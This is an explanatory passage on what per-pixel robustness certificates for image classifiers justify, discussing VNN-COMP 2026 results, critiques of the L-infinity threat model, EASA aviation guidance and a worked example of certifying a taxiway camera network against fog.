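An error in the distances has a similar effect. If the first pixel is 100 metres away instead of 50, its value at a visibility of 1,000 metres is 0.281 instead of 0.197. The real image is then 21 levels from the nearest image in the verified range, and the network's answer is wrong. A verifier can't detect either mistake, because it checks only the set it receives. Someone has to compare the model with photographs from the same camera and measure the residual before choosing η.

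## What does a certificate with a per-pixel bound entitle anyone to claim?

Suppose a developer says that a network is "certified robust to 8/255, hence to light fog and sensor noise." The 8/255 claim loosely describes a mathematical proof, but the claim about fog and noise rests on two assumptions that no verifier checks: that real foggy and noisy images lie inside the certified sets, and that untested images behave like the tested ones.

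### What the proof covers

A certificate applies to one image, so a claim about a whole network has to give the share of test images that have one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these shares for six networks trained specifically for certification. One, trained on CIFAR-10 for a bound of 8/255, classifies 57.2 percent of 10,000 test images correctly. A verifier proved that the answer stays correct for every perturbation within that bound for 35.5 percent of the test images. It reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 1.3 percent and found counterexamples for the other correctly classified images, about 20 percent of the total. A network described as "certified robust to 8/255" can therefore lack a certificate for almost two thirds of its test images.

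The proof is also only as reliable as the software that produced it. In the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 results from the fourth-placed verifier and one from the winner as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round at every step, so when scores are nearly tied, the network's output in use can differ from the one the verifier proved.

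Extending the result to untested images is a statistical inference. If the 10,000 images were a random sample of what the camera will see, the 35.5 percent figure would be accurate to about one percentage point. But they come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, not from a road camera. In use, the camera also records only the corrupted image, so nobody has the clean one. A verifier can still certify the ball around the recorded image. If the clean version lies within 8 grey levels of it, the network would give both the same answer, though that answer may be wrong.

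The assumption that fog changes each pixel by no more than the bound is false for ordinary outdoor scenes, because even the thinnest fog can change the pixel values of a dark object 50 metres away by 25 grey levels. Sensor noise stays within the bound only with some probability.

The evidence supports a longer and more modest sentence:

A verifier proved that the network's answer stays correct for 35.5 percent of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images if no stored colour value changes by more than 8 grey levels. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 levels stays within that limit in about 82 percent of images, but we did not test the network in fog.

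### Why critics call the ball a toy

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, calls the ball a toy game and has never treated it as a model of the world. Goodfellow explains that researchers use it because they want to know how a network handles images outside its dataset, but paying people to label every altered image is slow and expensive. Researchers instead copy the label from the original image and choose ε as large as they can without changing what the picture shows.

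The same reasoning explains the choice of the L-infinity distance. Goodfellow compared handwritten digits and found a 4 and a 9 at a Euclidean distance of only 2.83, while a 4 and a noisy copy of itself were 4.8 apart. By L-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any pixel, the noisy copy was 0.3 away and the nearest different digit 0.76. An L-infinity ball around a digit can therefore include a lot of noise without including a different digit, which is a good reason to use it in research but is unrelated to weather.

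Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object to papers that present this game as security. (Goodfellow is a co-author, so the two critiques aren't independent.) They ask anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons to describe at least one realistic situation in which an attacker would face those rules. One of their examples is a pirate who wants to stream a boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers don't mind, and the result lies outside any small ball around the original image.

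That critique covers only work motivated by security, but the demand for a scenario applies equally to weather. Anyone who uses 8/255 to model outdoor conditions should name a condition that changes every pixel by at most 8 levels, in any pattern. Rounding stays within this limit, but ordinary fog exceeds it.

The objection that Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) raise in *Position* would remain even if the ball contained all the fog. They point out that a certificate gives a distance to the nearest image with a different answer, but the original answer may be wrong. Their example is a classifier that gives every input the same answer, which makes it certifiable everywhere but useless. Dense fog can have a similar effect. Two of the traffic-sign networks described earlier labelled a uniform patch as a speed limit, and a verifier might well certify that answer because nearby grey patches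 look much the same. A certificate obtained in use therefore doesn't show that the network can recognise the sign.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use certificates to guide their search for adversarial examples. This matters for security but not for weather, because nobody chooses the fog to fool a network.

Robust training can also reduce accuracy on clean images. Goodfellow calculated that one defended ImageNet network would be a better choice than an undefended one only if at least about 7 percent of its inputs were adversarial. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 discussed earlier was less accurate than the ordinary one on both clean images and simulated fog, so it would be the worse choice for any mix of the two.

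### Why the ball is still worth using

The per-pixel ball can be defined exactly in one line, and anyone with the network can repeat the test. At VNN-COMP 2026, 13 verifiers worked from the same network and specification files, and the organisers checked each reported counterexample by running the network on it. A perturbation set learned by a generator is much harder to compare across projects, because its size has no physical meaning.

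A certificate for a ball also doesn't depend on a theory of fog, so it can't fail the way the proof for the foggy toy scene did when its model ignored the camera's encoding. It applies directly to stored pixel values and covers every error within its limit, including errors nobody thought to model, such as rounding or small differences between two programs that shrink or decode an image.

Searching for the worst case is useful even without an attacker. At 30 frames per second, a camera records 108,000 images an hour, so an error that affects one image in 100,000 would occur about once an hour. A test on 10,000 random copies would probably miss that error, but a proof would rule it out. If a network's answer changes when pixels move by less than one grey level, as happened with some traffic signs, its developer has found a real instability, even though random noise would seldom trigger it.

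A network with lower certified accuracy could still be the more robust one, because the verifier may run out of time on some images. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracies of 66.0 percent for a seven-layer network and 60.3 percent for a wider version. The verifier ran out of time on 6.6 percent of the images for the first network and 14.3 percent for the second. If all of those images turned out to be robust, the totals would be 72.6 and 74.6 percent.

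These are strong reasons to keep the ball as a common test and as a margin for small errors. They justify publishing the result for 8/255, but not the conclusion that the developer draws from it with "hence".

### Which sets verifiers compete on

VNN-COMP 2026 had 30 benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues describe 12 that involve images, not counting one that reuses older tasks. Eight of the 12 appear to use an ordinary pixel ball.

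| Benchmark | Set of allowed changes |
|---|---|
| Certified training | Ball of 2/255 or 8/255 (CIFAR-10), 1/255 (TinyImageNet) |
| Vision transformers | Ball of 1/255 |
| Traffic signs | Ball of 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, with no unit given |
| VGG16 | Ball on anything from one pixel to the whole image, no radius given |
| CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, CORA, YOLO | Ball, no radius given |
| MetaRoom | Pixel intervals produced by tiny camera movements |
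| Distribution shift | Sheared digits from a learned generator |
| cGAN, LinearizeNN | Ranges for the inputs of an image generator |

None of the 12 benchmarks uses a formula for fog, exposure or sensor noise. LinearizeNN comes closest, because it includes a controller for taxiing aircraft and uses two of the generator's inputs to represent changes in the environment. The traffic-sign benchmark tests only perturbations within a per-pixel bound, although its proposers mention shade, faded colours and lighting as difficulties in their photographs.

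MetaRoom projects a detailed 3D scan of a room into images from slightly different camera positions, with movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. It then keeps only the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The set of realistic images loses its structure at this step because the pixels can now vary separately, as in the box of intervals for motion blur.

Competition scores measure how well the verifiers perform rather than how robust the networks are. For the vision transformers, the benchmark's organisers removed most images with easily found counterexamples, along with those that a simple method could already certify. The share of remaining images that a verifier proves robust therefore isn't an estimate of how robust the transformers are.

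### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants about operating conditions, which the developer's sentence leaves out. In a September summary for other authorities, EASA (2026) calls for evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain", including robustness testing. Its suggested questions include where that domain ends, what people should not use the system for, and whether the validation covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. The summary sets no pixel bound and doesn't mention formal proof. A ball certificate could count towards the evidence on robustness, but it doesn't answer any of these questions by itself.

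The agency examined formal methods separately in a 2023 report with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. Collins also contributed a VNN-COMP benchmark for a network that estimates how long an aircraft component will last. The benchmark's robustness tests change 2 to 16 inputs by 5 to 40 percent. These percentages resemble the relative bound in the original weather argument, but the inputs are sensor readings over time, not pixels.

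The detailed requirements are not yet settled. EASA describes Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, as a first set of usable objectives and not as definitive guidance. It lists robustness and the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the challenges. EASA (2026) released the latest version, Proposed Issue 03, in June and opened it for comments until 12 August. This version covers more AI techniques and adds systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

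In November 2025 EASA also published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications that it presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a second proposal will link this framework to existing aviation rules. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that there are no regulatory guidelines yet on which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives for operating conditions. An applicant who relies on a pixel bound therefore has to justify it.

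### How to support a claim about fog

Someone who wants to make such a claim can start from the operating conditions instead of ε. In an invented example, a fixed camera at an airport watches a taxiway crossing 50 metres away, and a network labels each 32 × 32 greyscale image "clear" or "occupied". The developer has certificates for ε = 8/255 and wants to claim that the system works in light fog.

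The conditions should be measurable ranges. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) proposes defining them through explicit parameters of the data, and contrasts this with the scenario-based approach used for self-driving cars. For the crossing, the developer chooses daylight, a visibility of at least 750 metres, an exposure error of up to a tenth of a stop, and noise of 0.8 grey levels after the software shrinks the picture. The statement also needs the distance to the crossing, the camera's settings and the conditions it excludes, such as night and snow.

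The next step is to convert ε into the same units. The table uses the conversions from earlier sections, for a scene with pixel values from 0.1 to 0.8, an airlight of 0.8 and the usual power-law encoding.

| Condition | Range the developer wants to claim | What 8/255 covers by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 750 m or more | about 17 km or more |
| Exposure error | up to 1/10 stop | up to 1/8 stop |
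| Noise (standard deviation) | 0.8 levels | 1.8 levels, in 99% of images |

Fog at 750 metres moves the darkest pixels by about 70 levels, far beyond the bound of 8. An ε that covers other conditions separately may still not cover them together. Exposure and noise each fit within 8 levels, but a tenth of a stop moves a pixel at 0.8 by up to 6.5 levels, and covering the noise in 99 percent of images takes about 3.5 more, for a total of 10.

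The developer therefore switches to a perturbation set like the one at the end of the previous section. Haze and exposure vary within the stated ranges, and each pixel's value may then change by up to a further η.

The developer has to test this set against real photographs. Because the camera is fixed, it can photograph the crossing in clear air and again in fog, both empty and with a parked vehicle. Averaging several clear frames reduces the noise they add to the comparison. For each pair, software finds the haze level and exposure that bring the clear picture closest to the foggy one, and records the largest pixel difference that remains. The foggy image belongs to the set exactly when this difference is at most η. The developer should choose η using images from some foggy days and calculate the share of images inside the set on other days. Otherwise, the developer could simply enlarge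 η until every image fits.

Suppose η is 4 levels and the test consists of 300 pairs from 30 foggy days. The ordinary 8/255 ball contains none of the foggy images, while the new set contains 276, or 92 percent. If the pairs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 88 to 95 percent. But pictures from the same day show much the same fog, so the true uncertainty is larger. Even a perfect result on 300 independent pairs would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the set contains more than 99 percent of such images.

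The verifier then checks the new set around each of the 300 clear images. Suppose it proves the correct answer for 240 of them, or 80 percent. The developer then has to count the pairs that have both a certificate and a foggy image inside the certified set. Depending on the overlap, these make up between 72 and 80 percent of all pairs, and the count might be 225, or 75 percent. Multiplying 80 percent by 92 percent would be a mistake, because the scenes that the model fits badly may also be the ones that are hard to certify.

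For those 225 pairs, the proof guarantees a correct answer on the real foggy photograph. The other 75 photographs can still go through the network, and if it gets 69 of them right, the total is 294 out of 300. The developer can then write:

> In daylight fog, with visibility of at least 750 metres, the network was right on 294 of 300 photographs from 30 days. For 225 of them, a verifier had proved the answer correct for every combination of haze and exposure in the stated ranges, plus a change of up to 4 grey levels in each pixel. We did not test night, snow or other cameras.

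This claim holds only while its conditions are met. EASA's list of questions also includes how an operator will notice a loss of performance after deployment. A visibility meter at the crossing can help with this. When it reads less than 750 metres, neither the test nor the proof applies, and a person should check the crossing instead.
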